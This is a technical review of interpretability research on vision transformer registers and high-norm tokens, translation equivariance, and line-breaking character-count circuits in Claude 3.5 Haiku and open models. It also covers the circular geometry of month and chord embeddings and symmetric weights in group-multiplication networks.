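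Moving the activations to an extra token that starts as all zeros gives the model a register without retraining. This raised a large DINOv2's score on the object-location test from 32.2 to 53.8, close to the 56.2 of a model trained with registers. Setting the neurons to zero instead lowered OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, so the model needs these activations somewhere.

Jiang and colleagues also used the neurons to hide part of an image from the model. CLIP, the original model behind OpenCLIP, often misclassifies an object if someone has written the name of a different object on it. The writing misled CLIP in 50.5% of about 1,000 such photographs. This fell to 7.5% when the researchers moved the high norms onto the patches with writing. Covering the writing in the photographs themselves had about the same effect (7.6%). Because the researchers caused the change, this experiment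 is better evidence than the probes are that a patch loses its own content when it becomes a high-norm patch.

### Which models have them

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on more models. The results replicated well in the largest DINOv2. Probes identified the position of 45.5% of ordinary patches but only 7.6% of high-norm ones, while image classification was more accurate from high-norm patches (68.3%) than from ordinary ones (50.0%).

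Other claims, about model size and attention, did not generalise. Some small models have high-norm patches, and a small OpenCLIP model had at least as many as a much larger one. A patch can also attract a lot of attention without having a high norm, as in the second-largest DINOv2 model.

*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders on the small DINOv2 and found that the features of the top 2.37% of patches by norm mostly describe texture and background. What the study can show is limited because this model has no distinct group of high-norm patches, and the selected patches are probably just the upper end of the ordinary range.

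Baxevanakis and colleagues also tested two hierarchical transformers, which process images at several resolutions. In Swin, which limits attention to local windows, high-norm tokens were slightly better than ordinary ones for reconstructing pixels. In PVT, which has convolutions inside its layers, the probe correctly predicted the position of every high-norm token but only 37.8% of the others. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute PVT's positional information to its convolutions. But they defined high-norm tokens as the top 2%, which is about one per image on PVT's final 7×7 grid. If that token is nearly always in the same place, a probe can get a perfect score by always giving the same answer.

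### Background patches without large norms

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that high norms are a symptom of a more general problem. They measure how similar each patch's vector $x_p$ is to the vector $q$ that summarises the image:

$$S_p=\frac{x_p\cdot q}{\|x_p\|\,\|q\|}$$

$q$ is the class token in a vision transformer and the average over all locations in a convolutional network. The evaluation counts how often the highest-scoring patch lies inside the box marking the object in the photograph.

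| Training | ResNet | Vision transformer | With registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 68.4% | 42.7% | 41.5% |
| Images only (DINO) | 71.1% | 45.3% | – |
| Captions (OpenCLIP) | 53.9% | 39.8% | 37.6% |

DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, has no high-norm patches, yet its most similar patch is usually outside the object. In the other two transformers, adding registers removed the high norms but did not improve the score. The score was also low from the start of training, while the high norms in DINOv2 appeared only later.

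To check whether the background itself helped with classification, Shi and colleagues removed patches from the photographs and ran the classifier again. Removing the highest-scoring half did not reduce accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly, while removing the lowest-scoring 70% reduced it by up to 60%. The patches most similar to the summary therefore show little that the classifier needs, so their similarity probably comes from information that attention moved there from the object.

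Vision transformers can assemble their summary of an image in background patches, a behavior called "lazy aggregation". Training on whole-image labels rewards a good summary wherever the model assembles it, and photographs contain many background patches. Limiting attention to windows in every layer of a small transformer raised the score from 50.1% to 59.8% but lowered classification accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%.

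The comparison with ResNet does not completely isolate the effect of attention, since the two networks also compute their summaries differently. ResNet features are not strictly local either, since their receptive fields can cover the whole image.

Changing how a transformer forms its summary can also keep information about an object at the object's location. Shi and colleagues trained models to build each channel of the summary from only the patches with the most stable values. They measured stability by smoothing each patch's vector across its channels. DINO's score rose from 44.5% to 69.7%, close to the ResNet's, and the high norms disappeared from the models that had them.

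In *DINOv3* (2025), registers kept patch norms stable during long training, but the patches still became more similar to the class token and less useful for tasks such as labelling every pixel. An extra training objective remedied this by keeping the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the model. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) finds that the benefits of such an objective depend on model size and on which earlier model the objective uses.

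Attention can bring in information from anywhere in the image, so the vector at a location can stop representing that location. Whether this happens, and whether it produces high norms, depends largely on training. The convolutional networks tested did this less, but the evidence doesn't rule out that one could do the same.

### Shifting the image

One might still expect convolutional networks to be more consistent when an image shifts, since a convolution is equivariant to translation and a transformer's position vectors are not. In 2022, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, tested this on 410 trained image classifiers. They measured how quickly the output changes as the image begins to move:

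$$\mathcal L f(x)=\frac{d}{dt}\Big|_{t=0}T'_{-t}\,f(T_t\,x)$$

Here $T_t$ shifts the image by $t$ pixels, where $t$ can be fractional, and $T'_{-t}$ undoes the corresponding shift in the output. The result is zero for an equivariant function. Class scores have no location, so there is no shift to undo, and the measure is the rate at which the scores change.

More accurate models had smaller errors. Among models of similar accuracy, errors did not differ significantly between convolutional networks and vision transformers, and some transformers had smaller errors than many convolutional networks.

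The main reason is aliasing from coarse grids. Take a row of pixels with the values 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A layer that keeps every second pixel outputs only ones, but if the row shifts by one pixel, the layer outputs only zeros. Strides in a convolutional network cause this problem, and so does the first step of a vision transformer, which is a convolution with a stride as wide as a patch.

Nonlinear functions also cause aliasing, even when the grid keeps its size. For example, a wave that repeats every four pixels can have the values 1, 0, −1, 0. A ReLU turns these into 1, 0, 0, 0, which average 0.25. Shifting the wave by half a pixel gives 0.71, −0.71, −0.71, 0.71, and the average after the ReLU is 0.35. The sharp corners that the ReLU creates contain detail too fine for the grid, so the result depends on where the pixels fall on the wave. Both architectures apply such functions at every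 location.

Gruver and colleagues traced much of the equivariance error in convolutional networks to downsampling and nonlinearities. In vision transformers, the largest source was dividing the image into patches. Larger models, more data and better training methods often reduced the error more than adding an anti-aliasing filter did. Both kinds of network were less equivariant on images unlike those in training, so learned equivariance is less dependable than an exact symmetry of the architecture.

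Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) object in *Measuring Learned Equivariance* that this method must assume how a layer's features should transform. The method failed to detect the symmetry of networks that were rotation-equivariant by design, because their rotations also mix channels. This problem matters most for rotation in hidden layers. Comparing class scores under translation is safer, since the correct class stays the same when an image moves slightly.

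In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) take the more traditional view that vision transformers are more sensitive to small shifts than standard convolutional networks. The two positions may differ partly because Gruver and colleagues compare models of equal accuracy.

Michaeli and Soudry also made a transformer called XCiT less sensitive to shifts by filtering out the detail that causes aliasing and replacing zero padding with circular padding. After a random half-pixel shift that wrapped around the image's edges, the small version gave the same prediction 99.4% of the time, up from 89.8%, while its accuracy hardly changed (81.8% instead of 82.0%). But XCiT's attention computes weights between channels instead of between tokens, which makes it equivariant to shifts. The same filters would not make ordinary softmax attention equivariant.

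## Line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The positional signals described so far measure distance in tokens or image patches, but the layout of some text depends on characters. Old emails, source code and scanned court rulings often break every line at a fixed width, and a language model that continues such a text has to predict where each line ends. A token's index and positional encoding don't provide this information, because tokens vary in how many characters they contain. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks.

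Researchers took prose from many sources, removed its line breaks and put new ones at the last word boundary within a chosen width. The widths ran from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five. By the third line of a text, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

### A 50-character line

One prompt has a line width of 50 characters. Its last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long and leaves room for eight more. The next word, "aluminum", takes nine with the space before it, and the model predicts a line break with a probability of 0.79. In a second version, the atomic number is 50 and the next word, "tin", takes only four characters with the space, and the model continues the line.

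The model therefore has to combine the number of characters since the last line break, the length of a word it has not yet produced, and the width of the text, which it must infer from earlier lines. One line in the prompt is 49 characters long, and adding the next word, "the", would have brought it to 53, so the width must be between 49 and 52. At a width of 51 or 52, "aluminum" would just fit. Gurnee and colleagues studied how the model uses the lengths of earlier lines as an approximate width, but they did not test how well it combines such bounds from several lines.

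### Ten features along a curve

A linear probe can predict the number of characters in the current line after layer 1 with an $R^2$ of 0.985, though the model need not store the count along a straight line. Using a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers, Gurnee and colleagues found ten features in the first two layers that each respond to a range of counts. The ranges overlap, so two features are active for most counts. On the word "called", for example, the active features had ranges of roughly 35–55 and 45–65 characters.

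They then averaged the residual stream after layer 2 over all tokens with the same count, which gave 150 vectors. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, showed that six directions account for 95% of the variance. In these six directions, the averages form a twisted curve that looks like a helix in the first three. The ten features mark points along this curve, and combining two or three neighbouring features closely reproduces the averages.

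If character counts were represented along a straight line, the vector for 150 characters would have to be much longer than the vector for one, and normalisation would remove most of that difference. Giving every count its own direction would use 150 dimensions. A curve in a few dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart while all the vectors have similar lengths.

Fitting so many counts into six dimensions causes ringing: the vector for a count is similar to those of its neighbours, points partly away from those somewhat further along, and is slightly similar again to some beyond that. Gurnee and colleagues produced the same pattern by arranging 150 vectors in a circle, each similar only to its neighbours, and compressing them into five dimensions.

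### Adding up token lengths

The count comes mainly from attention, which affects it about four times as much as the MLPs do. Token embeddings already contain information about how long each token is. Heads in the first layer attend to the previous line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spread their attention over recent tokens. How much attention the line break still receives therefore indicates how many tokens have passed. (In models without positional encodings, a head can similarly count from the start token.)

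One first-layer head attends to the line break for about four tokens. During this time, its output supports counts of 5–20 characters and suppresses counts of 30–80. Once the head no longer attends to the line break, at least about eight tokens must have passed, and its output supports a default estimate of about 40 characters. The head lowers this estimate if the recent tokens are short and raises it if they are long. If each word, number and comma in the example is one token, "called" is the eighth token, so the default estimate would be close to the true count of 42.

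Other heads shift their attention away from the line break at different distances. Each first-layer head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the sum of these outputs is curved. Five of these heads predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93. Adding six heads from the second layer, which refine the first estimate, raises the $R^2$ to 0.97.

### Comparing the count with the width

The width has a similar curve, but the model represents it at the line-break tokens. Heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare the two. To see how, suppose that count $i$ and width $k$ are both points on a circle:

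$$c_i=(\cos\theta i,\ \sin\theta i),\qquad w_k=(\cos\theta k,\ \sin\theta k)$$

If the head's query-key matrix turns the width circle back by $\varepsilon$ characters, the score is

$$c_i^\top W_{QK}\,w_k=\cos\big(\theta(k-i-\varepsilon)\big)$$

The score is highest when $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the line width. A fixed-offset head with RoPE works on the same principle, but here the rotation is in the learned weights and the positions are in the vectors. If each count were a single number, the score would be proportional to $i\cdot k$, which has no peak at any particular distance.

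A single circle is not very precise. If it turns once in 150 characters, the score five characters from the target is still 98% of the maximum. The real curve bends more sharply through its additional dimensions, which narrows the peak.

Measurements by Gurnee and colleagues are consistent with this account. In the residual stream, the directions for count and width are most similar when the two are equal, but their cosine similarity never exceeds about 0.25. After a boundary head applies its query and key matrices, the similarity rises to almost 1, and the count best matches a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

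One boundary head is not enough, because its output can be nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. The model therefore uses several heads with different offsets. In one layer, the first head's output varies most when 0–10 or 15–20 characters remain, the second's when 10–20 remain, and the third's when 5–15 remain. The sum of their outputs distinguishes all of these distances.

The boundary heads read from a line-break token whose distance in tokens varies from line to line. Induction heads also read from a token at a variable distance, but they find it by matching words, while the boundary heads compare two quantities.

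### Deciding whether the word fits

Late in the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next token lie in nearly perpendicular sets of directions. This makes the decision simple. If the two quantities were the coordinates of a point $(i,j)$, with $i$ characters remaining and a next token of length $j$, the model would only need to check the sign of

$$(-1,1)\cdot(i,j)=j-i$$

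For "aluminum" this is $9-8=1$, so the line should break. For "tin" it is $4-8=-4$, so the word fits.

Gurnee and colleagues found a plane that separates the averaged vectors for tokens followed by a line break from those for tokens that aren't. On real text, it reached an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a token followed by a line break scored higher than one that wasn't in 91% of random pairs. Some features respond only when the next token is too long to fit on the line. The most influential feature in the aluminum prompt was of this kind, and its two main inputs were a feature that promotes "aluminum" and one that detects the approaching boundary.

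The explanation is least complete for this last step. The plane uses the length of the next token, but a long word may consist of several tokens. The study also does not explain how the model handles several plausible next words of different lengths.

### Changing the count

To test whether the model uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues removed the count's main directions from one early layer. Prediction became much worse only where the next token was a line break.

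They then changed the count in the aluminum prompt. If $\mu_c$ is the average vector for count $c$, they replaced each vector $a$ with

$$a-\mu_{42}+\mu_c$$

at "called", and made the matching change at "also", in three early layers. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they restricted the substitution to the six-dimensional subspace. Substituting a different number of remaining characters later in the network had a similar effect. The substitutions are good evidence that the model uses these vectors to decide, although they covered only one prompt.

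Knowing which heads do the counting also let Gurnee and colleagues disrupt the count. In git diffs, which list changes to a program's code, the characters "@@" mark a place where counting may need to restart. Some heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@". When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, the model no longer predicted the line break.

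They tried 180 two-character sequences in the same places. A line break usually remained the most likely prediction, but a few sequences disrupted that prediction, mostly ones associated with code, such as ">>" and "||". The disruption correlated with how much attention the counting heads gave to the inserted characters. The "@@" mark also affected the model's answers when it was asked directly which of two texts was shorter.

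### Curve detectors and place cells

Gurnee and colleagues compare the count features with curve detectors in vision models and with place cells, neurons that respond when an animal is at a particular location. In all three, the units respond to overlapping ranges of a continuous variable, and their pattern of activity gives the variable's value. The boundary features resemble boundary cells, which respond when the animal is at a particular distance from a wall.

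The character count features also resemble curve detectors in their geometry, since Gorton had observed similar ripples in the curve features of InceptionV1. But the two families differ in symmetry because orientations form a circle, while character counts start at one and do not wrap around. The count features also respond to wider ranges at higher counts, so adding ten characters does not simply shift the same pattern along the family, and the features are at most roughly equivariant. This widening fits the comparison with animals, whose perception of numbers also becomes coarser as the numbers grow.

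Curve detectors and count features also have different circuits. Each curve detector adds up pieces of curve at fixed offsets, using its own approximately rotated copy of the weights. The count features have no such copies, because many attention heads contribute to the whole curve of count features and their attention depends on where the last line break was.

Another difference is that place cells and most known curve detectors are individual neurons, while the count features are directions found by a dictionary. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes how sparse autoencoders can either represent a continuous curve with a few shared directions or "tile" it with localised features, depending partly on how sparse the autoencoders are. Some of the resemblance to place cells may therefore come from the method. But Gurnee and colleagues found very similar ranges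 with dictionaries of three sizes, so the division into features is not arbitrary. The evidence for the curve itself is stronger, because the curve also appears in averages computed without a dictionary.

### The same count in other models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the curve in open models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table shows how often some of the models predicted a line break where one was due, and how well a linear probe read the character count from each model's best layer.

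| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best layer | Probe $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.87 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 (accuracy range for all sizes) | 12.3–19.7% | 6 | 0.36 |

Even the largest GPT-2 did much worse than Pythia-410m, so size alone does not explain the differences. T-Tech suggests that training data with more wrapped text may matter. Pythia-160m predicted far fewer line breaks than Pythia-410m, although the count was equally easy to read in both models, so having the count is not enough to predict line breaks well.

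In the models that counted well, three directions accounted for at least 94% of the variance in the averages, compared with six directions for 95% in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The averages again resembled a helix, which made one turn in about 155 characters in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Three separately trained models would be unlikely to develop the same period, and this one is close to the 150 characters over which T-Tech measured the curve, so it may reflect the measurement range more than anything in the models.

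Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, give a further reason to doubt a regular helix. In Llama-3.1-8B, they compared individual tokens with an ideal helix,

$$u_v=\Big(\cos\frac{2\pi v}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi v}{T},\ \frac vT\Big)$$

where $v$ is the character count and $T=155$. For counts of 20–150, the helix explained 69% of the variance in the directions they examined. For counts of 20–300, it explained only 18%, because the real curve did not make a second turn in those directions.

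The model clearly uses the count. Removing the top three directions of the averaged vectors in layer 5 raised the average error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random directions had no effect. But removing the directions of the fitted helix had little effect within the range used to fit it, so the model does not seem to depend on that exact helix.

Todd and colleagues also tested whether making the curve more regular would improve line breaking. They trained small additions to the model's early layers to move the average vector for each count toward a chosen target, without rewarding correct line breaks. They compared this with ordinary training on the text and measured how many characters too early the model broke lines of up to 300 characters.

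| Training target | Average error in characters |
|---|---|
| No further training | 13.5 |
| Correct next tokens | 4.6 |
| Ideal helix | 7.3 |
| Count as a single number | 7.9 |
| Ideal helix in three random directions | 10.6 |

Training toward the helix nearly halved the error, but training a probe's output to match the count reduced it almost as much. Most of the benefit therefore comes from a more accurate count, and the helix adds a little. When Todd and colleagues copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9, so the training must have also changed other parts of the vectors that later layers use. The training also lowered the model's MMLU score from 65.4 to 62.5.

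A helix is thus a useful summary of the count over the range researchers have examined, but the evidence that models use its regular shape is weak. The method of comparing two curves seems more general. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found three heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that match the current position with a target length, much as boundary heads do. They first found them by asking the model for sentences with a given number of words. The heads' outputs peak at different points in the sentence, and their combined output is largest just before the end.

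The target does not have to be explicit. In prompts with several random strings of equal length, the model stores the length at the mark that closes each string. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at the first two closing marks with activations from a prompt with shorter strings, the model predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. Probes based on these heads also responded near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and cells in text tables.

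### Pictures made of text

A character count gives a position along a line, but text can also be laid out in two dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku for the row and column of a table. In larger tables, the row and column indices formed curves like those for character counts.

Anthropic reported in October 2025 that the same model also recognises objects in pictures made of text. A feature for eyes was active on the eyes of a face drawn with keyboard characters (ASCII art), on the corresponding shapes in SVG code, and on descriptions of eyes in several languages. SVG files describe a picture as a list of shapes with coordinates, so the model never receives a grid of pixels.

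The feature's activation depends on context. An "@" activates it after the top of a head drawn in characters, but not on its own. In SVG code, a small circle activates it only after a larger circle that could be a face. When the researchers moved the eyes above the rest of the face, the activation disappeared, even though the rest of the face came after them.

The causal mask explains why, in one SVG drawing of a dog, features for noses became active only after the researchers moved the nose's code below the code for the eyes. This move does not change the picture if the coordinates stay the same and the shapes do not overlap, so a convolutional network given the rendered picture would produce the same result in both cases.

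Related features can also change what a model draws. The researchers asked the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for an SVG face similar to an example, while lowering the activation of a feature that promotes the word "smile". As they lowered it further, the smile became a straight mouth and then a frown. Raising a feature for "cat" added ears and whiskers.

Anthropic describes these findings as preliminary, and they consist mostly of individual examples. The researchers did not trace how the model gets from coordinates to a feature for eyes. In another version of the dog, they moved the curves that form the mouth away from the eyes in the code, and the feature for mouths was then most active on a red collar. They could not tell whether the feature responded to the collar because it looked like a mouth, or because it was close to the eyes in the picture or in the code. Moving shapes in the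 picture while keeping their order in the code would help separate these possibilities.

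## The search for equivariance in language models

Character counts are at most a rough counterpart to InceptionV1's rotated families, but language models may contain closer ones elsewhere. Whether they do depends on what counts as the transformation.

Shifting a text along its positions corresponds to moving an object across an image, and weight sharing provides most of that symmetry in both architectures. Rotating an image corresponds to changing the content of a text without changing the positions, such as replacing "March" with "April", "small" with "hot", or an English sentence with a French one. A language model has to learn any such symmetry from its training data, as InceptionV1 did with rotation.

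Language models could have a counterpart to equivariance in their representations, their weights or their outputs. In the representations, replacing March with April would change the activations in the same way as replacing April with May, as if the model had shifted copies of one feature. In the weights, the connection between two features would be roughly equal to the connection between their transformed versions, $W_{a\to b}\approx W_{T(a)\to T(b)}$, as in the curve circuits. In the outputs, a change to the question would produce the matching change in the answer.

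Evidence of equivariance at one level of a model does not establish it at another. A model that has memorised which month follows which gives equivariant answers, even if the twelve memorised entries share no structure inside the network. A model could also represent the months on a perfect circle while the only neuron that takes input from the circle detects December.

### Months on a circle

Language models represent the months as points on a circle, in calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) attributes this circle to how often two months occur near each other in text, which depends mainly on the calendar interval between them.

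Their theory concerns word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word from how often pairs of words occur together. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ their separate probabilities. Training finds vectors whose dot products approximate the table

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\frac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}\approx\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

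An entry is positive if the two words occur together more often than they would by chance.

Suppose that for $n$ words arranged in a ring, $M_{ij}$ depends only on the interval, so that $M_{ij}=C(j-i)$ with $C(d)=C(-d)$. The table is then a convolution on a ring. Applying it to the wave $\cos\theta j$, with $\theta=2\pi k/n$ for a whole number $k$, gives

$$\sum_d C(d)\cos\big(\theta(j+d)\big)=\cos(\theta j)\sum_d C(d)\cos(\theta d)$$

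The sine terms cancel because $C$ is the same in both directions. The wave comes back multiplied by a constant, $\lambda_k=\sum_d C(d)\cos(2\pi kd/n)$, so it is an eigenvector of the table. The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue. If $\lambda_k$ is positive, the pair gives word $j$ the two coordinates

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda_k}{n}}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi kj}{n},\ \sin\frac{2\pi kj}{n}\right)$$

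which is a point on a circle.

The four seasons make a small example. Let the table contain 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones (invented values):

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.4&0.2&0.4\\0.4&1&0.4&0.2\\0.2&0.4&1&0.4\\0.4&0.2&0.4&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \lambda_0=2,\quad\lambda_1=0.8,\quad\lambda_2=0.4$$

The coordinate with eigenvalue $\lambda_0$ is the same for all four words. The once-a-year waves put spring at $(0.63,0)$, summer at $(0,0.63)$, autumn at $(-0.63,0)$ and winter at $(0,-0.63)$. The last wave raises spring and autumn $0.32$ above the plane and lowers summer and winter $0.32$ below it, so the circle bends into a saddle.

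Moving one season forward rotates the circle by a quarter turn and flips the sign of the last coordinate, regardless of the starting season. Thus $w_{j+1}=Rw_j$ with the same matrix $R$ for every $j$, which makes the representations equivariant. For the months, $R$ rotates the largest circle by 30 degrees.

The theory assumes that co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with the interval. This makes the slowest wave the strongest, and the amplitudes of fast waves shrink approximately as $1/k$, leaving a circle with small ripples. Historical years do not wrap around, so the theory predicts that they form an open, rippled curve like the one for character counts. A line with two ends cannot be shifted onto itself, and no single rotation takes every year exactly to the next.

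### Removing the months from the statistics

Karkada and colleagues computed embeddings for 25,000 words from 2.72 billion tokens of Wikipedia text. The embeddings of the months formed the predicted circle, as did the months' vectors in the language model Gemma 2 2B, which was given prompts such as "The month of the year is April". The exceptions also fit the theory. "May" was out of place in the word embeddings because it has another meaning, but not in Gemma, where the prompt made the meaning clear. The curve for the years had kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers so heavily that the word statistics there depend on more than the time between two years.

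They then set every entry for a pair of months to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance, and computed new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order.

Their explanation is that many other words also depend on the time of year. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", for example. Suppose that at time $t$ of the year, word $i$ is more common by a factor of $1+g(t-t_i)$, where $t_i$ is the word's own season. Averaging over the year gives

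$$P_{ij}=P_iP_j\big[1+K(t_i-t_j)\big]$$

for some function $K$, so all the seasonal words share the symmetry. The eigenvalues for the slow waves grow in proportion to the number of such words, while the months account for only 144 entries of the table. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

For word embeddings, this is good evidence that the statistics produce the circle. For Gemma, the evidence is only that the shapes match, because Karkada and colleagues edited a table of word counts and did not retrain a language model on altered text. Their theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves better than the absolute sizes because it assumes the table has no negative eigenvalues, when the real one has many.

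### Chords and stars

In October 2026 the theory was extended from shifts to other groups of transformations. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, start from a group whose elements $g$ rearrange a family of words without changing the co-occurrence table:

$$M_{gx,\,gy}=M_{x,y}$$

Storan and colleagues' result uses group representations. A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(g)$ to each element $g$ of a group so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements, $\rho(g)\rho(h)=\rho(gh)$. It is irreducible if it does not split into smaller representations. For a group in which exactly one element takes any given word to any other, they prove that the coordinates of the word vectors are entries of irreducible representations, and that the text determines only the size of each contribution. For the months, this gives the same circles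 as before. In a corpus of 17 million tokens, neighbouring months were typically 31 degrees apart on the first circle and 66 degrees apart on the second, compared with the predicted 30 and 60.

Chords can be transposed, which moves every note by the same amount, or inverted, which mirrors the notes and exchanges major and minor chords. The order of these two operations matters, unlike the order of calendar shifts. Storan and colleagues counted which of the 24 major and minor chords occur near each other in 371 Bach chorales. A table that gives a pair of chords the same value after both are transposed or inverted explained 82% of the variation. The strongest plane of the embeddings arranged the chords in the circle of fifths, and the predicted and actual chord vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.98. The average was 0.91 in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences.

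They also reanalysed the activations of Mistral Large 2, a language model with 123 billion parameters, for 188 stars and constellations. The main directions matched spherical harmonics, which are to a sphere what sines and cosines are to a circle. Five of the seven models they examined had these harmonics in the expected order.

For ChordBERT and Mistral, however, Storan and colleagues used similarities between the model's own activations instead of text statistics. If those similarities depend only on the angle between two stars, spherical harmonics follow mathematically, regardless of where the similarities came from. The test therefore shows an approximate symmetry in the activations but not its origin. They looked for the origin in astronomy books and found a weaker spherical structure, with an average cosine of 0.55 compared with 0.22 for shuffled stars. But they used only four of 24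 books, selected because they tended to mention stars together when those stars were close in the sky.

Representations provide the best evidence for a language counterpart, at least for families of words with regular statistics. Storan and colleagues acknowledge that many families will have no such symmetry. The match with InceptionV1 is also incomplete. The circle makes it possible for neurons to be shifted copies of one another. A neuron that responded most to March would have an activation proportional to $\cos(30^\circ d)$ for a month $d$ steps away on the main circle, and an April neuron would have the same response, shifted by one month. However, these studies measured the arrangement of the vectors and did not look for such neurons.

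### Networks that multiply permutations

Researchers have mostly studied symmetric weights in small networks trained on a group operation. A common example is $S_5$, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects. The network receives two permutations, $x$ and $y$, and must output $xy$, the result of applying $y$ and then $x$. It has a single hidden layer and no attention. It trains on part of the $120\times120$ multiplication table and fits that part early, but starts to get the rest right only much later, a delay known as grokking.

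Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that such networks turn each permutation into a matrix $\rho(x)$, multiply the matrices in the hidden layer, and score each possible answer $z$ by the trace

$$\text{tr}\,\rho(xyz^{-1})$$

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It is largest when $z=xy$, because the matrix is then the identity. The same method would work for the months, where $\rho$ is a rotation and the score is $2\cos(30^\circ(x+y-z))$. To find the month five months after November, $x+y=5+11=16$, so April ($z=4$) scores 2, March and May score 1.73, and October scores −2.

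In their main $S_5$ network, two irreducible representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and removing the rest of the scores did not make the network perform worse. The representations a network learned varied with its random starting weights, so they concluded that networks use the same general method but not the same circuits.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and found a different algorithm. Suppose a neuron helps determine whether $xy$ moves object 5 to place 1. The permutation $y$ moves object 5 to some place $p$, and $x$ moves the object at some place $q$ to place 1, so $xy$ moves object 5 to place 1 exactly when $p=q$. The neuron adds a number for $q$ (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4) to the negative of the number for $p$, and the sum is zero only when $p=q$. A ReLU discards negative sums, so a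 second neuron with reversed signs detects them. Together, the results for all 25 combinations of object and place identify the permutation. The title refers to the fact that the permutations sharing a value of $p$ or $q$ form a coset.

The disagreement is a warning, since both groups had access to every weight of a tiny network with an exactly known task. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, reconciled much of it. They found that the matrices $\rho(x)$ only reorder a small set of vectors. For $S_5$ this can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each object. The network has a neuron for each pair $(b,b')$ from this set, and up to scaling its weights are

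$$\text{from }x:\ b^\top\rho(x)\,a\qquad \text{from }y:\ -a^\top\rho(y)\,b'\qquad \text{to }z:\ -b^\top\rho(z)\,b'$$

with the same vector $a$ for the whole family. The weight from $x$ can take only five values, because it depends only on which of the five vectors $\rho(x)^\top$ turns $b$ into. This produces the constant values on cosets that Stander and colleagues had found, from the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues had found.

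These formulas satisfy the weight rule for curve detectors. Multiply the left input by any permutation $g$, and replace the neuron for $b$ with the one for $\rho(g)b$. Since $\rho(g)$ preserves lengths and angles,

$$\big(\rho(g)b\big)^\top\rho(gx)\,a=b^\top\rho(g)^\top\rho(g)\,\rho(x)\,a=b^\top\rho(x)\,a$$

so the weight is unchanged. The same substitution works for the output weights, and a similar one works for the right input. Multiplying an input by $g$ therefore just exchanges neurons within the family, as rotating an image exchanges curve detectors. The architecture does not require this.

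Wu and colleagues tested the explanation by using it to prove lower bounds on each network's accuracy without running every input. For 45% of the $S_5$ networks, the bound was at least 95%, and computing it was about three times faster than running every input. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful bound. For the other networks, the proof does not show how much of the computation the formulas describe.

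*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyses how training leads these networks to irreducible representations for arbitrary finite groups. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) covers further tasks, such as computing $xyx^{-1}$.

These networks show that training can produce symmetric weights for content as well as for images. But their task involves only the group, and every element appears about equally often in training, whereas language models learn cyclic tasks alongside everything else. Karkada and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Feucht and others, whose title states that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. If the model finds the month five months after November by adding 11 and 5 to get 16 and then converting 16 to April, it needs an extra step only when the sum exceeds 12. Such a circuit would treat November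 differently from March, even though both lie on the same circle.

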